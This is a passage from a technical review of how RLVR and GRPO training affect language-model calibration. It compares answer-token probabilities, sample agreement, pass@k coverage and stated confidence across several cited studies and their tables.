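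On visual mathematics, the trained model's answer probability was almost useless for finding errors, even though its accuracy was 80%, compared with 64% for direct answers. With reasoning, agreement among samples became more useful on three of the four tests but less useful on pet breeds, where reasoning also slightly lowered accuracy. The prompted comparison better isolates the effect of reasoning, since the trained model differs from the original in more than its use of reasoning.

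Welch and colleagues then tested whether mentions of the answer in the chain were responsible. On 3,900 of the knowledge questions, they hid every mention of the final answer in the chain and recomputed that answer's probability. The ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The comparison was less clear on visual mathematics, because hiding random tokens did substantial damage, perhaps by removing steps the calculation needed.

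The answer token becomes predictable because the text before it already contains or implies the answer. Length alone can't explain the increase in confidence, since longer chains tended to have lower confidence.

### Calibration after supervised training and GRPO

Yaldiz and colleagues also compared two ways of training the three Qwen3 models. They trained on 500 multiple-choice commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) in one set of runs and on 500 messages labelled safe or unsafe (OpenAI Moderation) in another. They tested each model on the rest of its own dataset and on a related one it had not seen, OpenBookQA or XSTest. The table shows accuracy and ECE in percentage points, averaged over the three models. The last column shows results for a remedy discussed below.

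| Test | Start | Supervised | GRPO | Modified GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 75.0 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 78.4 |
| CommonsenseQA, ECE | 22.5 | 7.4 | 18.7 | 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA, accuracy | 86.3 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 92.5 |
| OpenBookQA, ECE | 12.3 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation, accuracy | 79.4 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation, ECE | 19.3 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
| XSTest, accuracy | 79.8 | 83.0 | 84.6 | 85.4 |
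| XSTest, ECE | 18.9 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 10.3 |

GRPO lowered the calibration error (ECE) on all four tests, which Yaldiz and colleagues attribute mainly to higher accuracy. The averages support this explanation. In a fully concentrated model, accuracy and ECE add up to 100. Their sum ranged from 97.5 to 98.7 for the starting models and from 98.5 to 99.9 after GRPO. If the models were overconfident throughout, each sum equals the model's average confidence, so confidence rose slightly. On every test, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell.

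Supervised training had a much lower ECE, but it both replaced the right-or-wrong reward with log loss and removed the reasoning chain, because the supervised models output the label directly. With no chain, the probability of the label is the model's overall probability for that answer, and log loss trains that probability. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the loss and how much from answering directly. Supervised training on responses that include reasoning would help separate the two effects.

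Yaldiz and colleagues argue that RLVR can't correct the answer token's probability, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model samples, and almost none of those have moderate confidence. This explains why these models would stay near certainty with further training. But even if moderate-confidence responses were common, a right-or-wrong reward wouldn't favor them. In their appendix, Yaldiz and colleagues similarly argue that if a model began with a calibrated answer-token probability of 0.7, each rewarded response would push it higher.

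The proposed remedy therefore trains the answer token with its own loss, while GRPO still adjusts the reasoning. The target is full probability on the chosen answer if it is right and an even split among the options if it is wrong. The even split keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling below the others, so the final answer should still match the reasoning.

This target leaves some overconfidence in place. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right with probability *r* and there are *K* options. The average target for the chosen answer, and so the probability at which this loss is lowest, is

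$$r+\frac{1-r}{K}.$$

When *r* = 0.8, the best value is 0.9 with two options and 0.84 with five, or 10 and 4 points too high respectively. The measured errors on CommonsenseQA were larger than this formula alone would produce, so training probably hadn't reached the optimum. Yaldiz and colleagues gave the new loss a weight of only 0.001.

Even so, the modified training cut GRPO's average calibration error by 3.7 to 5.6 points on every test. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 points on CommonsenseQA and rose slightly on the other three. Each model's best checkpoint was selected on the test set, which makes the results of all the training methods look somewhat better than they would on fresh questions.

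After training, they also tried correcting the scores with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy. When they fitted the curve on some of the moderation examples, the GRPO models' ECE on the rest fell from 10.7–12.2 to 4.1–4.9. On XSTest it fell by 12 points for the largest model but by only 1 point for the middle one. They report no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the corrected scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones or mostly equal the average success rate.

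### Averages over the whole response

Some researchers measure confidence over the complete response instead of the answer token. In *C$^2$GSPG* (2025), a method for training calibrated reasoning models, the confidence of a response of *n* tokens is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token *t*. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a longer response doesn't automatically have lower confidence.

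Ma and colleagues, who compare their method with *C$^2$GSPG*, probably used a similar length-adjusted average when they reported that GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They define token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, and their appendix describes it as a sequence probability that combines the tokens' log probabilities. But a plain product doesn't fit the reported numbers, because a 1,000-token response would need an average token probability of 0.99998 to have a probability of 0.98.

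On that reading, the rise to 0.98 means that the model's text became more predictable to the model. It doesn't measure how often the model would repeat its answer, because most tokens in a reasoning chain are ordinary words and symbols whose probability has little to do with the answer.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how little the answer contributes to a response's average token entropy. Qwen2.5-7B's responses to graduate-level science questions averaged 602 tokens. In a subset of these responses, entropy was 0.0536 at the answer token and averaged 0.2232 over the whole response. Excluding the answer token changed the average only to 0.2237, so the average almost entirely reflected the surrounding prose.

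Ma and colleagues' evidence that calibration got worse also depends on an unusual measure they call positive calibration error, which is meant to count only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. In the text, they report a rise from 0.312 to 0.362 for AIME 2024, but in their results table these figures are averages over five sets of mathematics problems. On AIME 2024 alone, the measure rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

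As defined, this measure can never exceed ECE, because it adds up only some of the same terms. Yet after GRPO it averaged 0.362, while ECE was about 0.26. The reported values must come from a different formula, perhaps one that divides by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of by the number of all answers. A measure like that can rise while the total error falls.

The total error did fall. The table averages their results for token-based confidence over the five sets.

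| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.263 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.776 | 0.749 |

ECE fell on all five sets, and AUROC fell on four. Ma and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B and found that ECE fell in nine of ten comparisons, but they don't say which kind of confidence they used to calculate it.

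The reported ECE of 0.37 can't have been calculated from the average confidence of 0.98. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 42.5% after training, so an average confidence of 0.98 would give an ECE of at least 0.55. The confidence curve must come from other questions, such as the training set, or from another way of combining token probabilities. The run is therefore good evidence that token probabilities rose, slight evidence that they became less useful for identifying errors, and weak evidence that RLVR increased miscalibration overall.

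### Asking for a Yes or No

A token's probability can be more informative if the token answers a question that the chain of thought hasn't already settled. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) let a model finish its answer and then asked whether the answer was correct, allowing only Yes or No. Their score was the probability of Yes divided by the combined probability of Yes and No. They used it for grade-school word problems (GSM8K) and for trivia questions with and without supporting documents. For four classification tasks, they instead used the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels.

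They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on data from the same tasks in three ways: supervised training, GRPO and DPO (a preference method). The data included Yes-or-No questions about the model's own answers. The table shows average results across the three tasks that used Yes and No.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.822 |
| Supervised | 73.1% | 0.049 | 0.910 |
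| GRPO | 74.0% | 0.131 | 0.851 |
| DPO | 73.0% | 0.114 | 0.777 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO make confidence less reliable. Both clearly did worse than supervised training, but GRPO improved both ECE and AUROC over the starting model on these tasks. Higher accuracy explains little of this improvement. On trivia without documents, accuracy rose by only 0.2 points while ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.191.

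The GRPO model's Yes-or-No probabilities moved close to what we would expect from its reward. A model given a right-or-wrong reward for self-assessment scores highest when it always says Yes to answers that are probably right and always says No to the rest. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's trivia answers by confidence into ten equal groups, and the table gives accuracy and average confidence for seven of them.

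| Group | Start: accuracy, confidence | GRPO: accuracy, confidence | Supervised: accuracy, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 17%, 0.00 | 14%, 0.00 | 5%, 0.12 |
| 3 | 24%, 0.23 | 17%, 0.00 | 15%, 0.23 |
| 4 | 34%, 0.98 | 30%, 0.00 | 23%, 0.31 |
| 5 | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.01 | 44%, 0.46 |
| 6 | 59%, 1.00 | 67%, 0.96 | 64%, 0.64 |
| 8 | 82%, 1.00 | 89%, 1.00 | 91%, 0.86 |
| 10 (highest) | 94%, 1.00 | 96%, 1.00 | 98%, 0.94 |

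Before training, the model's confidence jumped from near 0 to near 1 at an accuracy of about 30%. After GRPO, the jump came between 44% and 67% accuracy. Averaged over all ten groups, the starting model was overconfident by 18 points and the GRPO model was underconfident by 5. The GRPO model's probabilities were still extreme, but not all of its errors were overconfidence, since it also gave almost no chance to answers that were right 30% or 44% of the time.

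Supervised training on the same Yes-or-No questions uses log loss instead, and the supervised model's confidence rose gradually with accuracy.

Xie and colleagues describe this supervised step as a repair for models that have had reinforcement learning. They say their starting model had been through GRPO. (The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes distillation from larger models for the original 4-billion-parameter model, but Xie and colleagues used a later version.) They didn't apply the repair to the model they had trained with GRPO themselves, and they tested all the models on the same kinds of tasks used in training. The result shows that training with log loss can calibrate a model's self-assessment after reinforcement learning, at least on familiar tasks.

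The model was trained on its own correct responses to preserve accuracy. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered it to 83.1%.

Extreme probabilities can also make it hard to control a model's behavior with a confidence threshold. In one test, the model answered trivia questions from memory and looked up documents only if its confidence was below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, but increased the supervised model's from 2% to 84%. With a threshold of 0.7, the supervised model got 95% of the accuracy gain available from always looking things up, while doing so for only 58% of questions. When both models looked up documents for about 20% of questions, their accuracy gains were similar, at 8.3 points for the supervised model and 7.9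 for the starting model, so the main benefit of the supervised model was that people could adjust how often it looked things up.

Reasoning chains are one cause of near-certain answer tokens, but some models produce such tokens without a chain. On the four classification tasks, the models apparently output labels directly, yet the starting Qwen3 model still gave most of its labels a probability near 1, and its ECE averaged 0.165. GLM-4-9B averaged 0.041 on the same tasks without any extra training.

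### Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash* that token probabilities often don't move in the same direction as answer frequency during training, which suggests that these probabilities don't measure confidence in the answer. The researchers sampled 32 responses per problem from several models before and after RLVR, using five sets of mathematics problems, and measured token entropy over the complete responses and answer entropy over the final answers.

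| Before → after RLVR | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B → ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-32B → DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-7B → AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B → Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-14B → AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

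Answer entropy fell in every pair, but token entropy rose in two of them, so the final answers became easier to predict even though the individual words became harder to predict. Token entropy also can't reliably rank models by how varied their answers are. Of the two 7-billion-parameter models, Skywork had lower token entropy than AceReason but slightly higher answer entropy.

Response length also matters because the entropy of a complete response is roughly its average token entropy multiplied by its length. ProRL shortened the average response from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500, so the entropy of its complete responses fell by about a quarter even though its token entropy rose. DAPO lengthened responses from about 1,400 tokens to 5,000, which raised the entropy of complete responses more than fivefold. Answer entropy fell by about half or more in both cases.

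Wu and colleagues did not measure calibration, and accuracy rose in every pair, so the lower answer entropy may have been justified. But their results mean that token entropy during training can't show whether a model is becoming more or less certain of its answers.

The same separation appears among responses to a single question. Bahuguna drew 64 responses to each of 198 multiple-choice science questions and examined those whose answer differed from the most common one. In the typical minority response, the model favored its chosen letter over the next best by at least 20.4 in log probability, or odds of more than 700 million to one. At least three quarters of the minority responses had odds above 22,000 to one. These answers should have had low probabilities if the answer token reflected the model's overall uncertainty. Bahuguna had set thresholds for both results in advance and tested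 them once, on 69 questions not used in earlier analysis.

These margins still differed slightly between correct and incorrect responses. Across all the questions, 82% of correct responses had odds above 22,000 to one, compared with 76% of incorrect ones. But when Bahuguna compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (95% interval −5.0 to +2.2). The answer token's probability could help slightly in deciding which questions to trust the model on, but it gave no detectable help in choosing between conflicting answers to the same question. The model was small and had no reasoning training, and an attempt to repeat the test on a second model produced no usable data.

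## Hard problems and unfamiliar problems

A model whose samples are right 60% of the time might solve every problem in 60% of its attempts, or always solve 60% of the problems and never solve the rest. RLVR tends to move models from the first pattern towards the second. On the problems a model never solves, its confidence depends on whether its wrong answers agree with each other.

### Certain successes and certain failures

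Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern by drawing up to 1,024 responses per problem from base models and from versions trained with RLVR. The trained models solved more problems with one response per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model outscored its trained version by about 9 points at 128 responses.

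A separate experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition-level problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one response (pass@1) and with 256 (pass@256).

| GRPO steps | Training problems: pass@1, pass@256 | Held-out problems, same source | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9, 67.2 | 10.2, 69.1 | 34.5, 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1, 66.3 | 25.1, 68.3 | 74.4, 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6, 65.3 | 27.1, 66.6 | 75.4, 96.0 |
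| 450 | 42.5, 64.3 | 28.3, 63.9 | 76.3, 95.4 |

Success rates on individual problems show where the losses come from. On Minerva, training increased the number of problems that Qwen2.5-7B almost always solved and reduced the number it solved 10% or 20% of the time. But it also increased the number the model never solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

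Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, explain the crossover with a formula. If $P_i$ is the chance that one response solves problem *i*, then over *N* problems

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-(1-P_i)^k\bigr].$$

Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its responses and another in 5%. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 27.5% and its pass@64 is 98%. If training changes the two success rates to 90% and 0%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@64 falls to 50%. The untrained model already has a slightly higher pass@3.

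Rare successes can disappear because GRPO provides no training signal when every response in a group is wrong. With the groups of eight that Yue and colleagues used, a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets no right answer in 66% of groups. GRPO then doesn't penalise a wrong answer that all eight responses share, and the model's behaviour on that problem changes mainly through training on other problems.

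Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so the trained model's lower entropy explains only part of the gap.

Not all RLVR training reduces coverage in this way. Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that combined two to five operations. Of the problems the starting models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% reached a success rate of at least 12.5% after training, and the average success rate on this 22.6% was about 60%. Improvements at each step can have this effect, because a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in 0.24% of its attempts, but at 70% per step it solves it in 17%. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some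 single operations they had already mastered.

### Missing right answers and shared wrong answers

A fall in pass@k shows that right answers have become rarer on some problems, but not what replaced them. In the two-problem example, the trained model never solves the second problem. If its wrong answers there are scattered and the most common makes up 10% of responses, its average confidence over the two problems is 50%, which equals the accuracy of its plurality answers. If 95% of its responses there give the same wrong answer, its average confidence is 92.5%, but its accuracy is still 50% and its pass@64 is the same as before.

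The first case seems to be more common in reasoning models working on competition mathematics. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 problems from contests held in 2025 and 2026. The most common answer among 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, none of the 16 responses had the right answer in 57% of cases. Yet when they drew eight more responses, five or more repeated the wrong answer in only 31% of cases, and all eight did in 8%.

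Their percentages also allow a calibration check. The eight new responses played no part in choosing the answer, so the share that repeat it is a fair estimate of how often the model gives that answer.

| New responses repeating the answer | Share of all cases | Answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 48.0% | 96% |
| 7 of 8 | 11.6% | 88% |
| 6 of 8 | 9.4% | 76% |
| 5 of 8 | 7.5% | 82% |
| 4 or fewer | 23.5% | 36% |

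When at least five responses repeated the answer, average frequency and accuracy were both about 91%. The averages match partly because errors cancelled out. Unanimous answers were right slightly less often than their frequency implied, and answers with five repeats were right more often. Still, the average gap between frequency and accuracy was only about 5 points.

That is good calibration for hard, recent problems, but the wrong answers came from only 57 distinct problems, and averaging three models could hide errors in each. Ma and Zhang sampled at temperature 0.6, which raises agreement. They did not test the models at an earlier stage of training, so the figures can't show whether RLVR improved or worsened their calibration.

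### How often strong agreement is wrong

Agreement has been a much worse guide on multiple-choice science questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 responses that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. They wrote their own prompts and drew 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions with four options each.

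| Model | Average agreement | Plurality answer right | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, same questions | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted to reason | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1-mini's did, but they were no more accurate. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed model versions and a single prompt. In that test, both models were 48% accurate, and GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement (89% compared with 82%).

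These models date from April 2025 and had no reasoning training, so RLVR on reasoning chains can't have caused their shared wrong answers. Bahuguna found the same problem on GPQA in two small models, also without reasoning training. On the questions where the responses agreed most, the plurality answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama was more accurate on the questions where its responses agreed least. Bahuguna considers agreement's failure to predict accuracy unexplained.

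Ding also tested three Claude models that reason before they answer, with ten responses to each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rates were 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. So confident errors also occur in models that reason. But the test was small, was run without control over temperature, and included no earlier versions of the same models.

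Two features of GPQA, the fixed order of its options and possible mistakes in its answer key, probably make all these models look more overconfident than they are. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common choice had the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. Some of the agreement therefore came from a preference for a position in the list. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models missed six of 46 shared questions, including one where every model chose D and the key gave B. If the key is wrong, a confident correct answer counts as an error.

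Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, examined where agreement on wrong answers comes from. They took each set of 50 responses in Ding's data whose plurality answer was wrong, and used other sets of responses to the same question to estimate how often the model gives each answer. They then simulated votes by drawing answers independently at those frequencies, kept the votes with a wrong winner, and compared the agreement in them with the agreement in the real sets.

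On GPQA, the simulated agreement was 81% to 93% of the real agreement, depending on the model and prompt. On AIME, it was 59% to 78%. In new samples from five open models, where Zhang and colleagues kept the prompt and settings fixed, the simulation matched the real agreement almost exactly on both benchmarks. Most of the agreement therefore comes from a stable preference for one wrong answer to a particular question. The rest of the agreement in the GPT-4.1 data may come from differences between participants' prompts, because all 50 responses in a set shared one participant's prompt. On AIME, a simulation that let the preferences vary between sets more than accounted for the rest.

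The strength of this preference varies widely between models of similar accuracy. Qwen3.8-27B answered 42% of GPQA samples correctly, and Gemma4-31B answered 47% correctly. When the plurality answer to a question was wrong, it made up an average of 58% of Qwen's samples for that question and 93% of Gemma's, calculated from the agreement index that Zhang and colleagues report.

Their experiment doesn't show whether reasoning training affects these preferences. They don't say whether the open models reasoned before answering. Four of the five solved only 1% to 5% of AIME samples, so the models may have answered without much reasoning or run out of tokens.

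Agreement still helped identify better answers in the GPT-4.1 data. For each model and prompt, Zhang and colleagues looked at the 20% of results with the highest agreement. On AIME, GPT-4.1's plurality answers were right in 42% of these results, compared with 12% of its individual responses overall. Across all models and prompts, accuracy in these high-agreement results ranged from 42% to 83%. But agreement was far too high to use as the probability that an answer was right.

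### Choosing hard questions without choosing errors

If researchers define hard questions as the ones a model got wrong, any model with confidence above zero will look overconfident on them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On the 200 it missed, it has 80% confidence and 0% accuracy, so it looks overconfident by 80 percentage points. On the other 800, it looks underconfident by 20 points. Both gaps come from how the questions were sorted, so neither is evidence about the model's calibration.

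Sorting questions by the model's own success rate creates a milder form of this problem. Zhang and colleagues sort questions this way to show that voting lowers accuracy on hard ones. For example, voting lowered GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy by 9 points on GPQA questions that it answered correctly in about 13% of samples. This describes voting's effect on such questions, but a calibration test on them would be misleading. Most of the plurality answers are wrong because the researchers selected questions that the model usually gets wrong. Selecting questions with half of the responses and measuring calibration with the other half wouldn't solve this, since a question with a low success rate in one half will usually have a low success rate in the other.

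A calibrated model can also be overconfident on questions selected because another model missed them, since models share errors. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the rate expected by chance. Suppose a second model misses 200 of the 1,000 questions and the calibrated model misses half of those. Its accuracy on this group is 50%, so it is overconfident by 30 points there and underconfident by 7.5 points on the rest. The overconfidence matters to anyone who uses the model on such questions, but it doesn't mean the model is overconfident in general.

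A better test chooses questions by criteria that don't depend on the models' answers, such as how many people solved them, the level of the competition they came from, or the number of steps they require. A large gap between confidence and accuracy on such a group is a real weakness, because a user could identify these questions in advance and lower the confidence. Choosing questions on which the model's own samples disagree is also fair, since calibration requires confidence to match accuracy at every level of agreement.

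Tests that choose questions by source give mixed results. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on a harder set. But in Ding's data, agreement exceeded accuracy by less on the harder set. GPT-4.1's plurality answers were right on 48% of GPQA results and 17% of AIME results, while the gap between its agreement and accuracy was 41 points on GPQA and 29 on AIME. The gap was smaller on AIME in all four combinations of model and prompt. The number of possible answers probably explains part of this. A GPQA question has only three wrong options, whereas an AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers can vary more on AIME.

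An average over easy and hard questions can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a test is half easy questions and half hard ones, and training raises all of a model's answer frequencies by 10 points without changing its most common answer to any question.

| | Accuracy | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 95% | 80% | −15 | 90% | −5 |
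| Hard half | 55% | 70% | +15 | 80% | +25 |
| Whole test | 75% | 75% | 0 | 85% | +10 |

Before training, the average gap is zero, even though the model is miscalibrated on both halves. The average also depends on the mix of questions, and would be +9 points if 80% of them were hard. The two halves' errors don't cancel in ECE here because their confidence levels differ. But ECE is 15 points both before and after training, so it doesn't show that training improved calibration on easy questions and worsened it on hard ones. Reporting the gap separately for each half would show both changes.

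### When certainty carries over but accuracy does not

RLVR can make a model more consistent on unfamiliar problems without making it more accurate, because much of what it learns applies to more than one kind of problem. Suppose an unfamiliar problem takes five steps. Four are routine, and the model always gets the fifth wrong in the same way. If it gets each routine step right 70% of the time, about 24% of its responses reach the same wrong answer (0.7 to the fourth power). Suppose training on other problems then raises its reliability on the routine steps to 99%. About 96% of its responses now reach that wrong answer, and its accuracy is still zero.

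This happens only if the mistake is systematic. If the model gets the fifth step wrong in a different way each time, its answers will stay scattered no matter how reliable the other steps become. If it can do the fifth step, the same training makes it both more consistent and more accurate. Wang and colleagues found this when training on single operations helped models solve longer problems.

The long training run by Yue and colleagues suggests that the concentration of a model's answers can carry over to new problems more than gains in accuracy do. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 points on held-out problems from the same source, while pass@256, a measure of coverage, fell by 2.0 points on the training problems and 4.4 on the held-out ones. This is one run, and it is only indirect evidence about confidence because pass@256 doesn't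 measure how often wrong answers agree.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* also reports that sharpening generalises across problems, but in models trained without an answer key. In these models, each problem's direct effect on itself weakens as the training set grows, while an effect shared by all the problems does not. RLVR also updates weights that all problems share, but its reward favours right answers, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

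Yu, Niu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, comparing models before and after training on HotpotQA. On other question sets, calibration mostly got slightly worse when the models answered from memory, but when one model had passages to reason from, its calibration and accuracy both improved. These results fit the idea that certainty carries over to all kinds of questions, while accuracy carries over only where the model can use what it learned. But all the test sets were factual questions, much like the training data.

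There appears to be no published test of a larger shift, such as training a model on mathematics and then measuring the calibration of its answer frequencies in law or medicine. Such a test would need many samples per question from the same model before and after RLVR, on new questions chosen without reference to its errors. If the share of the plurality answer rose while its accuracy stayed the same, the increase in certainty would have transferred to the new field without an increase in accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and the results collected in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compare RLVR models inside and outside their training domain, but they use the models' stated confidence rather than answer frequencies.

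## Confidence that the model states

Users are more likely to ask a model how sure it is than to draw dozens of samples or inspect its token probabilities. The model replies with a number or a phrase. This stated confidence is a separate output, and RLVR normally doesn't score it, so a response ending "42, and I am 99% sure" gets the same reward as one ending "42, and I am 55% sure".

A concentrated answer distribution can therefore occur with any stated confidence. The overconfident model in the opening example gives its usual answer in 95% of its samples but is right on only 60% of questions, a gap of 35 points. If it writes "95%" beside its usual answer, its stated confidence is also 35 points too high. If it writes "60%", its stated confidence is calibrated, and if it writes "30%", its stated confidence is 30 points too low.

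A reward based only on whether the answer is correct doesn't directly favour any particular stated confidence, even when the training prompts ask for one. Once the reasoning and the answer are fixed, every confidence level the model could write after them earns the same reward, so the updates to stated confidence cancel out on average. Stated confidence can still drift, because the same weights produce it and the reasoning, and training changes what the reasoning contains. Some methods include stated confidence in the reward, but GRPO can push forecasts to extremes even with a proper scoring rule.

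### How researchers ask, and why the replies are round numbers

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, told each model to solve a question, assess its certainty and pick one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90 to 100%). Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked for a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the model for its confidence twice, once before it attempted the question and once after showing it its own answer.

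Models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, however researchers ask for it. Michael and colleagues measured this on LifeEval, a test they designed. The model reads a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual chance for any guess. Six chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, and five reasoning models did so in 61.1%. Michael and colleagues also analysed the token probabilities of three models, and fewer than 1% of those were multiples of 5%. They attribute the rounding to models imitating people, who also round when they state how sure they are.

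Rounding confidence to the nearest 5% does little harm by itself, because it changes each number by at most 2.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a multiple of 5% in 98.8% of its replies and still had a lower ECE on LifeEval (0.063) than any of the chat models (0.085 or more). A more serious problem is that some models use only a few values, mostly high ones. On the trivia set TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave more than 80% of its answers a confidence in one of the two highest bands, but only 72% of all its answers were right.

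AUROC can also be misleading when a model states only two confidence values. Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from one reasoning model's chains and asked for its confidence again. The model then almost always chose the bands around 65% and 95%. Its AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.782 to 0.837 because answers in the higher band were usually right and those in the lower band usually wrong. But its calibration got worse, with ECE rising from 0.042 to 0.109.

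The confidence that models state by habit can also be too low. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models, partly on questions that nobody could be expected to answer. Models identified their answers to these questions as guesses and stated 25% confidence, even when their accuracy was far higher.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two with factual questions and four with harder multiple-choice problems. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC. In the other three it had a lower AUROC. The results for two reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in both main tables, so one model's results are probably a copying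 error. Excluding one of these two models leaves 27 of 30 comparisons in which the reasoning model did better on all three measures.

The table shows results for the other four models on the factual questions, with the non-reasoning model first in each pair.

| Models | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
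| Qwen2.5-Instruct → OR1-Preview | 71.8% → 73.8% | 0.129 → 0.052 | 51.7% → 47.0% | 0.297 → 0.219 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

All four reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts on NonambigQA, so their improvement there must have come from stating lower confidence. If every model was overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and that sum was 7 to 13 points lower in the reasoning models.

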